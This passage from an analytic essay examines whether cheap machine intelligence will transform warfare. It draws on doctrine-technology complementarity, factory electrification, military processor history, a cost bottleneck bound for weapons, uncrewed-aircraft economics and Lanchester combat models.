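He found very little change in operational concepts or military organisation. American concepts still emphasised long-range fire, manoeuvre and control of information, with AI as an addition. Some Chinese strategists were writing about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would help to dominate an enemy's perception and psychology, but this was long-term thinking. Neither country had altered its military organisations because of AI. The version on CSET's website also concludes that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs fundamentally in the near term. In a longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels thought AI more likely to complete the revolution Ogarkov had described than to start another.

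The technological half of this judgement is now out of date. By August 2026, AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones were reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). The organisational half was a reasonable reading of public evidence in 2022, but that evidence has two possible explanations. AI may not have been good enough to justify reorganising anything, which is roughly what Daniels thought. Or it may already have been good enough for some purposes, and armed forces were slow to change. Better and cheaper AI removes the obstacle only in the first case.

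### Complementarity in numbers

Let *F* be a force's military effectiveness. The first number in the brackets is 1 if the force has the new technology and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if it has adopted the new doctrine. Technology and doctrine are complements if

*F*(1,1) − *F*(1,0) − *F*(0,1) + *F*(0,0) > 0.

Moving two terms across gives *F*(1,1) − *F*(0,1) > *F*(1,0) − *F*(0,0). In words, the technology adds more to a force that has the new doctrine than to one that has the old. An invented example:

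| | Old doctrine | New doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old technology** | 100 | 90 |
| **New technology** | 110 | 180 |

Here the sum is 180 − 110 − 90 + 100 = 80, so the two are strong complements.

An army might test the technology by equipping one battalion, leaving a similar one as it was, and having both fight by the existing manual. That test would compare 110 with 100 and show a gain of 10 percent, which could easily be lost among differences in weather, terrain and commanders. Testing the new doctrine without the technology would show a loss of 10 percent. Adding the two results gives a forecast of no change, but adopting both would produce a gain of 80 percent. To find that gain, the army would need another battalion with both the new equipment and the new doctrine, and enough time for it to get good at using them.

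Two US Army reorganisations are real counterparts to the 90 in the table. In the 1950s the army replaced its regiments with small, dispersed "battle groups", five to a division, designed for a battlefield on which both sides used tactical nuclear weapons. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, writes that nuclear weapons turned out to be politically unusable, and that this "Pentomic Army" had groups too small for prolonged fighting and command posts too fragmented to direct them. Plummer also cites Future Combat Systems, for which the army began redesigning its units in the early 2000s around unmanned equipment that never matured. The programme cost tens of billions of dollars. He concludes that the American military should not reorganise around AI yet.

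This is good evidence that doctrine can change too far ahead of technology and do damage, but it is weaker evidence for waiting, because an army that never tries the lower right-hand corner of the table cannot learn whether the value there is 180 or 95. Plummer proposes small field experiments, which seems right as long as the units involved are allowed to change how they fight as well as what they carry.

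The table also shows why people keep arguing about how much credit technology deserves. Technology adds 10 if it comes before the doctrine and 90 if it comes after. Both figures are correct, and no fact about the war in question will settle which one is technology's real contribution.

To add price to the example, let the technology cost *p* and the change of doctrine cost *c*, both in the same units as effectiveness. The cost of changing doctrine includes retraining and the resistance of officers whose careers depend on the old ways. Making both changes beats making neither if *p* + *c* is less than 80, and beats buying the technology alone if *c* is less than 70. If *c* is 40, an army does best to change nothing while *p* is above 40, however fast the price is falling. When *p* drops below 40, both changes become worthwhile together and effectiveness jumps from 100 to 180. If *c* is 75,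 the army will buy the technology once *p* is below 10, but its effectiveness will stay at 110 even if the technology becomes free.

So a fall in price can change doctrine, which supports Wales, but the effect may arrive late and all at once, and a stubborn enough army will miss most of it. A bottleneck can delay the effect in the same way. If headquarters can identify ten targets an hour and the guns can engage ten, doubling only one of those rates doesn't increase the number of targets engaged, but doubling both doubles it.

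The sum need not be positive. Satellite navigation is a substitute for skill with a map because it made that skill less valuable. An AI aid that helps poor marksmen more than good ones would likewise be a substitute for training. For many office tasks the sum is probably close to zero. Plummer recommends using AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and administration because it can help with them without new kinds of units. Wales's simple version of the argument, in which benefits follow price, should apply best to these tasks.

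### Electric motors in factories

The standard economic example is the electric motor. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used it around 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. *Computer and Dynamo* treats both machines as "general purpose engines". Economists now call them general-purpose technologies, which are useful across the whole economy but need many further inventions to deliver their benefits.

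In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine or waterwheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories (David's figure, repeated in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Many owners who bought motors used them to turn the old shafts in sections, each driving a group of machines. This "group drive" left the building and the order of work largely unchanged.

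The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories no longer needed heavily braced walls and could be light, single-storey buildings. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and could change one section without stopping the whole plant. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the productivity gains to the 1920s. For about three decades before then, output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few isolated inventions cannot explain it.

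Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that the greater output from the same workers and equipment was more important. An accountant who judged the electric motor by the fuel it saved would have missed most of its value. A defence ministry that values AI by the salaries it saves may be making the same mistake.

Price also mattered. David and Wright say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when the real price of power from regional utilities fell substantially. Before the 1920s it was often unprofitable to scrap a factory that still worked, so owners could have good reason to wait. In the same period, and for reasons unrelated to electricity, war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade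 before, which gave employers new reasons to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and this change in the labour market, so the motor and the rebuilt factory explain only part of it.

The comparison between factories and armed forces works well for the technology but poorly for the incentives. A factory owner sees profits every year and can watch a rival's new plant, while an army may go decades without a serious test. Krepinevich notes in *Cavalry to Computer* that it took the Second World War to convince the world's major armies, including much of the German one, that Germany's concept of armoured warfare worked. An army also faces an enemy trying to make its new methods fail. Both differences suggest that *c* is higher for armies than for factories, at least in peacetime.

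### Is "revolution" too easy a label?

Krepinevich counted about four military revolutions in two centuries in his 1992 report, and as many as ten in six centuries two years later. Definitions also vary. Among those CSBA collects, Krepinevich's requires a dramatic gain in effectiveness, while another requires a shift that makes some of a dominant power's core skills obsolete or creates new ones, so the two may not identify the same events. Kievit and Metz reviewed the literature in 1995 and found that much of it concentrated on defining and describing revolutions. *Signs of a Revolution*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial from the same period, complained that the name implied a suddenness that wasn't there. The military historian Christopher Lawrence (2025), who reposted one of Marshall's memos in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, has always preferred "evolution".

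Krepinevich answered the objection about speed by arguing that the size of the change makes it revolutionary, however long it takes. Hindsight is a more serious problem, because an analyst who knows who won can nearly always find some concept or organisation that the winner had and the loser lacked. If a technology disappoints, the analyst can say that the right doctrine was missing, so no outcome could prove a theory used this way wrong. Analysts can avoid this by naming the missing complement in advance. Daniels partly did so by listing signs to watch for, such as new doctrine that incorporates AI and guides training.

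The idea of military revolutions has also influenced the changes it was supposed to describe. At a Hoover Institution event, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider said that two beliefs had dominated thinking about new military technology in the United States for 30 years. One was the belief in military revolutions, which she traced to Marshall's office. If planners buy weapons because they expect a revolution, the purchases are poor evidence that one is happening.

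In *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, a War on the Rocks podcast of 29 October 2026, Michael Horowitz, Stacie Pettyjohn, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Evans were still discussing whether a revolution is under way, whether it matters, and whether it is only about drones and AI. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, had said a year earlier in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that the question of what counts as revolutionary had overwhelmed the 1990s debate, and that it is more useful to ask what is changing and how. He thought the winners in such periods are rich forces that can also reorganise in time. Asking what is changing and how seems the best way to treat the RMA literature, because the four parts are a useful checklist even for someone who never uses the label.

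### Biddle: skill in using forces

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, doubts that new doctrine is needed. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that how an army uses its forces (force employment) explains victory better than its numbers or weapons do. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had learned to survive modern firepower. They spread out, used cover, fired to suppress the enemy while small groups moved, and combined infantry closely with artillery. Defenders held positions in depth and kept reserves. Biddle calls this the modern system. It is hard to learn, and armies differ greatly in how well they use it.

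Weapons have improved enormously since then, but Biddle argues that this mostly hurts exposed troops, and that troops who have mastered the modern system lose much less. New technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies without changing the skills they need. In July 1944, for example, British forces attacked a deep German defence in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the defenders had, but failed to break through.

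Biddle argues that no proposed definition of a revolution in military affairs identifies any revolutionary period since 1918. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, which Krepinevich led, replied that this is plausible only because Biddle restricts the claim to conventional war, which leaves out nuclear weapons. That is true, but it doesn't help predict how AI would affect conventional war. The replacement of battleships by aircraft carriers is a harder case for Biddle, though his theory is mainly about fighting on land.

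Biddle would agree with Rogers, in the SL4 exchange, that cheap intelligence achieves little by itself, but he would disagree that it changes "the concept of military conflict itself". In his theory, the complement that matters is the modern system, which is old but which many armies still lack. That theory could fail for AI if cheap sensors make hiding much harder, as Libicki expected, because the modern system depends on hiding. Even a skilled army would then lose its main protection and need methods that nobody had in 1918. If camouflage, decoys and dispersion keep up with the sensors, Biddle's account should still hold.

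### An incomplete forecast can still be right

Complementarity is a weaker objection to Wales than it first appears. He concluded only that cheap machine intelligence would have important military implications. In the invented example it does, and including the doctrine he left out raises the effect from 10 to 80. A forecaster who ignores complements will usually be wrong about when the effect arrives and who benefits, but may well underestimate its eventual size.

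To show that Wales was wrong, Rogers needed one of two claims. He could have argued that armed forces find change so difficult that they will stay at 110 however cheap intelligence becomes, which is a claim about institutions. Or he could have argued that no doctrine would make cheap intelligence worth much, so that making both changes would yield something like 115. His point about the strength of materials and the speed of mechanical parts is closest to the second claim, which depends on engineering.

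## Engineering: what limits weapons when computing is cheap

American weapons in 2001 ran on old, slow chips, as Rogers said, but several of today's most important tasks need far more computing than those chips could supply. His point about materials and mechanics has held up better. If AI became free and nothing else about a weapon changed, the same budget would often buy only slightly more weapons. Engineers can save much more by redesigning an aircraft to fly without a crew.

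### Military processors in 2001

Rogers chose his examples fairly. Rhea (2000) found in *Microprocessors* that the radar data processor of the AWACS early-warning aircraft used a MIPS R3000, and that Aegis cruisers and an upgrade to the Patriot missile used a later chip from the same family. The computer in the F-16 fighter ran at 1.8 million instructions per second, hundreds of times slower than a new home computer.

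Rhea's explanation differs from Rogers's, though. Chipmakers replaced their products every three to five years, while a military platform typically took five to ten years to develop and then stayed in service for 20 more. An old chip may therefore reflect only the date when engineers froze the design.

The F-22 fighter, which was about to enter production, supports both explanations. Wilson's *F-22 avionics designers rely on obsolescent electronics, but plan for future upgrades* reports that its main processor, an Intel i960, had been out of production for four years. But the manager of its electronics said the team had not yet identified any function the computers couldn't handle, and the aircraft had room for more. Rogers made a very similar point.

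The F-22, however, needed more than one old chip, because it combined the reports of its radar and other sensors into a single track for each target. It had a cluster of 35 i960s, which together ran about a billion instructions per second, plus special signal processors that ran another three billion. The Avionics Handbook's *Lockheed F-22 Raptor* (2001) says that each signal-processing module drew nearly 80 watts and needed liquid cooling. Nvidia's 2025 graphics card does more than 10,000 times as many operations per watt, although the operations are not quite equivalent.

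### Tasks that needed more computing

Even the F-22's four billion operations per second fell short of the ten billion that Moravec thought necessary to find objects in clutter. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, does about four billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to label one small picture. A single i960, running at 30 million operations per second, would take more than two minutes to do this, and the F-22's processors together would take about a second. Smaller programs need perhaps a tenth of the work, but a gun that had to recognise a running man in 2001 would still have been far too slow.

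Computing was also too expensive in 2001 to produce such a program. Training ResNet-50 in the usual way means showing it 1.28 million pictures 90 times, which takes nearly three billion billion operations. Intel's best desktop chip of April 2001 would have needed about 13 years at its peak speed. A laboratory could have split the job among hundreds of machines, but it would have had to repeat the job many times, because researchers train many bad programs before they find a good one.

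Navigation without satellite signals supports Rogers's argument better. Cruise missiles already navigated this way with the modest computing on Moravec's list, helped by expensive instruments and maps prepared in advance. A small drone can instead estimate its movement by comparing successive pictures from a cheap camera. This takes much more computing but replaces some of the expensive instruments.

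Coordinating many vehicles can use almost any amount of computing. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to assign 20 drones to 20 targets, one drone per target. Standard methods find the best assignment quickly if the value of each pairing is independent of the others. But when the value of sending one drone depends on where the others go, no known method is fast for every large case, so planners accept a good assignment that may not be the best.

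Computing did become the bottleneck in the F-35 fighter. Aviation A2Z (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, promoted the aircraft's new computers as having about 37 times the processing power of the old ones. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the cost of this upgrade at $1.8 billion in 2024 and called the upgrade critical to the aircraft's wider modernisation. The Pentagon would not have paid that much if the old processors had been sufficient.

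The F-35's new computers did not remove its other limits, which include software, electrical power and cooling. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: 'Action Needed' to Solve F-35 Block 4 Issues* reports that hardware and software problems delayed combat-capable aircraft with the new computers by three years, and that some further improvements must wait for an engine upgrade around 2033. GAO wrote in 2025 that the engine work is meant to supply more electrical power and cooling. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* puts the impact of the engine's power and heat constraints at $38 billion.

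### The bottleneck bound

Suppose a weapon costs *C*, and intelligence accounts for a share *s* of that cost, whether as chips, software or trained people. If intelligence becomes free, each weapon costs (1 − *s*)*C*, so the same budget buys 1/(1 − *s*) times as many.

When intelligence is 10 percent of a weapon's cost, making it free multiplies the number of weapons a fixed budget buys by 1/0.9, or 1.11. When it is 60 percent, the multiple is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

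If intelligence becomes *k* times cheaper instead of free, a fixed budget buys 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as many weapons, where *s* is intelligence's share of a weapon's original cost. With *s* at 60 percent, a thousandfold fall in price gives a multiple of 2.496 and a millionfold fall gives 2.500. Wales's lowest and highest forecasts of computing power would therefore have almost the same effect on the number of weapons, even when intelligence makes up most of a weapon's cost.

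A crewed fighter is closer to the 10 percent case. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, estimated in 2019 that training a new F-35 pilot cost about $10 million. The aircraft costs roughly $80 million, so training the pilot accounts for about 11 percent of the combined cost. If a free program replaced the pilot and the jet stayed the same, an air force could buy about an eighth more aircraft for the same money.

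The bound applies only to the number of weapons a budget can buy, not to what they achieve. If a better program doubles the share of missiles that hit, the same budget produces twice as many hits even if the price of a missile stays the same. The bound also depends on engineers keeping the rest of the design. If removing the crew lets them cut the remaining cost by a fraction *r*, the multiple becomes 1/((1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)), and *r* can raise it much more than *s* does.

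### What changes when the crew is gone

A cockpit adds more to an aircraft's weight than its own parts weigh. If an aircraft must carry a fixed load *L*, and its structure, engine and fuel together make up a fraction *f* of its total weight *W*, then *W* = *L* + *fW*, so *W* = *L*/(1 − *f*). If *f* is 0.8, each kilogram of load adds five kilograms to the total weight. Removing 300 kilograms of pilot, ejection seat, canopy and oxygen equipment would then make the aircraft 1,500 kilograms lighter.

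That is a useful saving, but a loaded fighter can weigh more than ten times as much. Most of the saving has to come from building aircraft that do less. Vernon argues in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that drones are not automatically cheaper than older systems, and that the best way to make them cheaper is to radically reduce their size and complexity. Cheap computing helps with this indirectly, because a good small camera and a chip that can interpret its pictures weigh less than the older equipment, so the aircraft can shrink too.

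Removing the pilot might also improve performance. Asia Times cites estimates that pilots reduce a jet's ability to manoeuvre, accelerate and hold high speeds by as much as 80 percent, but says the figure is open to dispute. An air force that wants the extra performance must pay for a stronger airframe, which offsets some of the saving.

Uncrewed jets may save more on training than on leaving out the cockpit. The Mitchell Institute (2021) put the cost of flying an F-16 at about $21,000 an hour. If pilots fly one for 200 hours a year, mostly for practice, that comes to $4.2 million a year, and after 17 years the total exceeds the aircraft's $70 million price. Software doesn't need regular practice, so an air force could keep uncrewed jets in storage and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. It could also buy airframes with a much shorter flying life. It would still need some flights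 to train the people who work with the jets, and the stored electronics would age as the F-22's did.

The last change is that commanders can accept losses. AFRL's *XQ-58A Valkyrie*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes an experimental uncrewed jet as "attritable", meaning that it can fly several missions but is cheap enough to lose in combat. If an air force flies an aircraft until the enemy shoots it down, the average airframe cost per mission is the aircraft's price times the chance of losing it on each mission. A $3 million jet with a 10 percent chance of loss costs $300,000 per mission, while a $70 million jet with a 1 percent chance costs $700,000 and also risks a pilot.

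But the crewed jet carries far more. The Mitchell Institute lists up to 16,000 pounds (about 7,300 kilograms) of external load for the F-16 and 600 to 1,200 pounds or more inside the Valkyrie. At the loss rates above, delivering a full load costs about $100 per kilogram with an F-16 and about $550 with a Valkyrie carrying 1,200 pounds. The Valkyrie is cheaper per kilogram only if the F-16's chance of loss exceeds about 6 percent per mission. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition lost fewer than one aircraft per thousand combat missions. On these prices, uncrewed jets make most sense against strong air defences, or for jobs that don't need a heavy load, such as scouting and acting as decoys.

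An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot gets few of these benefits, because it keeps the cockpit. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* presents such aircraft as one way to manage the transition until armed forces trust the machines. Fendley of Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie, says in the same article that fighter crews need to trust an uncrewed aircraft completely, and that the company uses only AI whose behaviour is predictable.

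### RAND's cost ratio

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) examines what follows if AI makes large numbers of uncrewed aircraft affordable. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the paper estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly similar to the Valkyrie would. If the pilot accounts for 10 percent of a crewed fighter's cost, replacing the pilot with free AI would reduce the cost by a factor of only 1.11. To reach 4.7, the rest of the aircraft would have to become about 76 percent cheaper.

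Other published prices give very different ratios. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an American programme to build uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. *Updating Augustine's Law*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the jets' expected price with that of a planned crewed fighter.

| Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft | Price ratio | Source of prices |
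|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 | Similar to the Valkyrie | 4.7 | RAND, in ScienceBlog |
| F-16, about $70 million | Valkyrie, $2–3 million | 23–35 | Mitchell Institute |
| Planned next fighter, $300 million | CCA, $25–30 million | 10–12 | CSIS |
| F-35, about $80 million | CCA, $25–30 million | 2.7–3.2 | ScienceBlog and CSIS |

RAND's ratio of 4.7 is near the cautious end. China doesn't publish what it pays for a J-20, so the ratio depends on estimated prices for both the crewed aircraft and the robotic one. If a J-20 costs about $100 million, the robotic fighter would cost about $21 million, much closer to the price of a CCA than to the Mitchell Institute's price for a Valkyrie. All four ratios compare purchase prices, so they probably understate the saving on training and flying. They also compare aircraft with different abilities, so they overstate the saving for any job that needs a crewed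 fighter's range, sensors or load.

The cheap aircraft may not stay cheap. The programme that led to CCA began with a target of $3 million per aircraft, and CSIS notes that the expected price rose about tenfold in eight years. More recently, Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* still put the target at around $25 million. An air force that keeps adding sensors and range to a robotic fighter will eventually pay most of what a crewed one costs.

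A military may also keep paying for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, expects uncrewed jets to support pilots. If so, the crewed fleet and its training stay in the budget. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, describe a larger change, in which forces use many expendable machines that cost orders of magnitude less than today's platforms and are just good enough for their part of a mission.

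### What stays scarce

Energy is the plainest physical limit. Jet fuel holds about 43 megajoules per kilogram and a good lithium battery about 0.9. Electric motors waste less energy than engines do, but that closes only a small part of the gap. For a battery-powered aeroplane in steady flight, range is approximately

*R* = *eηqb*/*g*,

where *e* is the battery's energy per kilogram, *η* the efficiency of the motor and propeller, *q* the ratio of lift to drag, *b* the battery's share of total weight and *g* the strength of gravity. None of these terms is intelligence. A program can choose a better route or help an engineer to improve the wing, but a brilliant pilot and a mediocre one have nearly the same battery. Payload competes with range, because each kilogram of cargo leaves less weight for the battery.

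Smarter guidance can replace some of a weapon's explosive. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the charge, so halving a weapon's miss distance has about the same effect as making the charge eight times larger. But a small charge cannot destroy a bridge or a deep bunker even if it hits the right spot, and armies still need explosives factories. The United States stopped producing TNT in 1986, and the army did not order a new plant until November 2024.

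However much computing is available, a radio channel of bandwidth *w* can carry at most *w* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second, where *S* is the signal power and *N* the noise power. If a jammer raises the noise so that *S*/*N* falls from 15 to 1/15, this limit falls by a factor of about 43. A drone needs less capacity if it filters its own data, as Libicki's sensors were to do, and one that can finish its task alone may not need a link at all. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that most drones in Ukraine still depended on links to human pilots, which both sides therefore jammed.

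Fleets of cooperating drones face the same problem. In Jordan Schneider's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz suggested that one person might oversee 50 weapons designed not to communicate with each other, because an enemy could jam or hack their signals. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, added that methods that work in the air may fail under the sea, where the alternative to radio is clumsy acoustic modems.

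Shortages of parts and factory capacity can limit a force even after it has bought its weapons. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The programme lacked spare parts, which better software can't replace. Its recovery plan relies on companies to deliver more than $7 billion in additional parts and material, but capacity for key parts remains short. Smaller drones do without many of these parts but need enormous numbers of motors, batteries and cameras.

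### Could AI loosen the limits?

AI might also loosen Rogers's limits by helping engineers find stronger materials, design aircraft faster and run better factories. In Schneider's interview, Horowitz imagined AI as 10,000 tireless Einsteins and said it might produce materials that reflect less radar, batteries that make laser weapons more practical, and sensors that find submarines. He said it was hard to know in advance which would come when. Schneider said a dramatic new material in a weapon would convince him, but no clear public example has appeared since.

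There is some room for better materials. A flawless crystal of iron should withstand roughly 20 gigapascals, but the strongest steels used in aircraft parts fail at about 2, mostly because of tiny defects. This gap is at odds with Rogers's claim that weapons routinely approached the theoretical limits of strength. A program that predicts which crystals are stable solves only part of the problem, because engineers must still control defects in a full-sized part and test how it wears.

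The best laboratory evidence is modest. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that MatterGen, an AI system that proposes crystals with chosen properties, had designed a material that a laboratory then made. They asked for a stiffness under compression of 200 gigapascals, and the sample measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the material was essentially a compound first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. The experiment still demonstrates a useful way to search for materials, but it is poor evidence that AI can discover new ones.

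A widely discussed paper claimed a much larger effect, reporting that an AI tool let scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. This removes what had looked like the best evidence from an industrial laboratory, though it doesn't show that AI is useless in materials research. AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in fields where each idea needs a furnace and a long test.

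Aircraft design is a more encouraging case. The US Air Force chose two companies to build CCA prototypes in April 2024, and both aircraft had flown by the end of October 2025. The F-22, by contrast, entered production ten years after its designers set the baseline for its electronics. But a CCA is a simpler aircraft, and the companies had earlier designs to build on. The flights are therefore evidence that uncrewed jets can be developed quickly, but they are little evidence of how much AI helped.

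Better design software has not stopped fighter prices from rising. In 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, or 12 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. CSIS finds that prices kept rising rapidly through 2024. Computer-aided design and vastly cheaper computing arrived during that period, and a former Pentagon comptroller, Dov Zakheim, was puzzled in 2004 that they had not at least held costs level. Air forces seem to have used better tools mostly to build more complicated aircraft.

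CSIS's counterexample is SpaceX, which spent about $400 million to develop its Falcon 9 rocket and the smaller rocket before it. A government cost model predicted almost $4 billion for the Falcon 9 alone under NASA's usual management, and $1.7 billion even under more commercial management. SpaceX's competitors could buy the same computers, so this is strong evidence that organisation can matter more than the price of design tools.

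Software is the most promising place for AI to help soon, because current models can write it and software delayed the F-35's new computers. GAO also recommended in 2025 that the programme make more use of digital models that developers can test in simulation. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report: Only One in Four F-35s Fully Mission Capable* noted in 2026 that new F-35s were still arriving with software problems that kept them from flying all their missions. The bottleneck bound also applies to time. If writing software takes 40 percent of a development programme's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the programme finishes at most 1.67 times as fast, unless simulation also replaces some of the flight tests.

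Automating manufacturing could raise the bound. The price of an airframe includes the wages of engineers, machinists and managers at every supplier, and in many rich countries labour receives between 50 and 60 percent of national income. If AI and robots did all of that work for nothing, *s* might reach 60 percent across the whole supply chain, and a budget would buy up to 2.5 times as many weapons of the same design. Cheap AI alone would not achieve this, because much of the work is manual and needs expensive robots. Over a longer period, automated factories could make cheaper robots and machine tools, and the bound would stop applying. Gubrud's warning about fully automated military production describes that case, which remains a projection.

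## Combat models: what follows if intelligence is no longer scarce

The bottleneck bound gives the number of extra weapons a budget buys when intelligence is free, but not how much those weapons help in a fight. The RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, published in January 2026, addresses that question. It assumes that human brainpower no longer limits armed forces, which is nearly everything Wales predicted. It then examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

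The report offers a framework and a preliminary assessment, based more on models than on data. Its conclusion is close to Rogers's. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers expect that forces that add AI to their existing methods will lose to forces that rethink them, and they consider the organisational problem as hard as the technical one.

### Quantity against quality

The first contest uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. One side has *A* aircraft and the other has *B*. Each aircraft on the first side destroys enemies at a rate *α*, and each on the second at a rate *β*. If every aircraft always has a target in reach, losses follow two equations:

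d*A*/d*t* = −*βB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

Multiplying the first equation by *αA* and the second by *βB* makes both right-hand sides equal to −*αβAB*. The left-hand sides must then be equal too, so *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity starts above zero, the second side runs out of aircraft first. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each aircraft times the square of the number of aircraft, which is Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because a bigger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

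In the example that ScienceBlog reports, 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, meet 950 cheaper aircraft. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the larger force has a strength of 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference.

The cheaper swarm wins "every time", as ScienceBlog puts it, only because the equations leave out chance. The margin is thin, and either adding 17 of the better aircraft or making each of them slightly more than ten times as effective would reverse the result.

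The same article describes the better fighter as able to kill nine enemies for every one it loses. Under the square law, that ratio holds only at the start of a battle between equal numbers. Here the 300 better fighters destroy 646 aircraft before they are all lost, a ratio of about two to one.

To match a ninefold advantage in effectiveness, a force needs three times as many aircraft, because three is the square root of nine. The larger force therefore costs less only if each better aircraft costs more than three times as much. At RAND's estimated price ratio of 4.7, the 950 cheaper aircraft would cost about a third less than the 300 better ones.

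Lanchester also proposed a linear law, which reverses the result. It assumes that each side's loss rate is proportional to the product of both sides' numbers, so that d*A*/d*t* = −*βAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αAB*. Then *αA* − *βB* stays constant, and strength is effectiveness times numbers rather than numbers squared. The better force has 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and it wins with about 194 aircraft left. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a small increase in numbers can easily make up for poor fighting ability under the square law but not under the linear one. A force that relies on numbers would need nine times as many aircraft to match the better one, and would save money only if the better aircraft cost more than nine times as much.

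RAND's ratio of 4.7 lies between three and nine. So if the better aircraft is nine times as effective, whether quantity is the cheaper way to win depends on which law applies.

### Which law fits real combat

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire, and linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and to modern indirect fire, such as artillery aimed at an area. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) explains that the linear law for hand-to-hand fighting describes a series of one-on-one duels. The larger side's extra fighters have to wait their turn. When fire is aimed at an area, a larger force puts more targets under each shell, which cancels part of the benefit of its numbers.

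The square law is a reasonable approximation for air combat if every aircraft knows where the enemies are and can switch to a new target at once. The linear law is probably closer if aircraft have to search for each other, or pair off and lose sight of the rest.

Neither law has a good record against actual battles. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Models to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, had daily data for both sides and found that no basic version of the law fitted either battle particularly well or was consistently better than the others. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, has written about a wider "base of sand" problem, which is that modellers build detailed simulations on very little evidence about the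 structure of combat.

The evidence on aircraft is worse for RAND's example. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined data from several air campaigns and concluded that air combat does not obey a square law at the tactical level. They found a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence, which the usual emphasis on massing aircraft for an offensive had obscured. On their evidence, a calculation needs to account for which side is attacking.

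RAND's historical comparison doesn't settle the matter. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so under the square law the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to offset it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets* reports that by April 1944 American fighters outnumbered Germany's conventional ones by six or eight to one, and jets were much rarer. With that advantage, the Americans could have won under either law. Germany was also short of fuel and trained pilots, and the jets' engines wore out quickly.

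The researchers also treat nine to one as roughly the largest quality advantage a side can expect against a sophisticated rival. That is a reasonable guess from history, but both sides had human pilots in every case it is based on. Better AI could widen the gap if one side has it first, or close it if both sides buy the same program.

Cheap intelligence might itself move air combat towards the square law. Aircraft that share what they see and divide up their targets would waste fewer shots and spend less time searching. Jamming their links would push combat back towards separate duels, so the value of numbers depends partly on communications.

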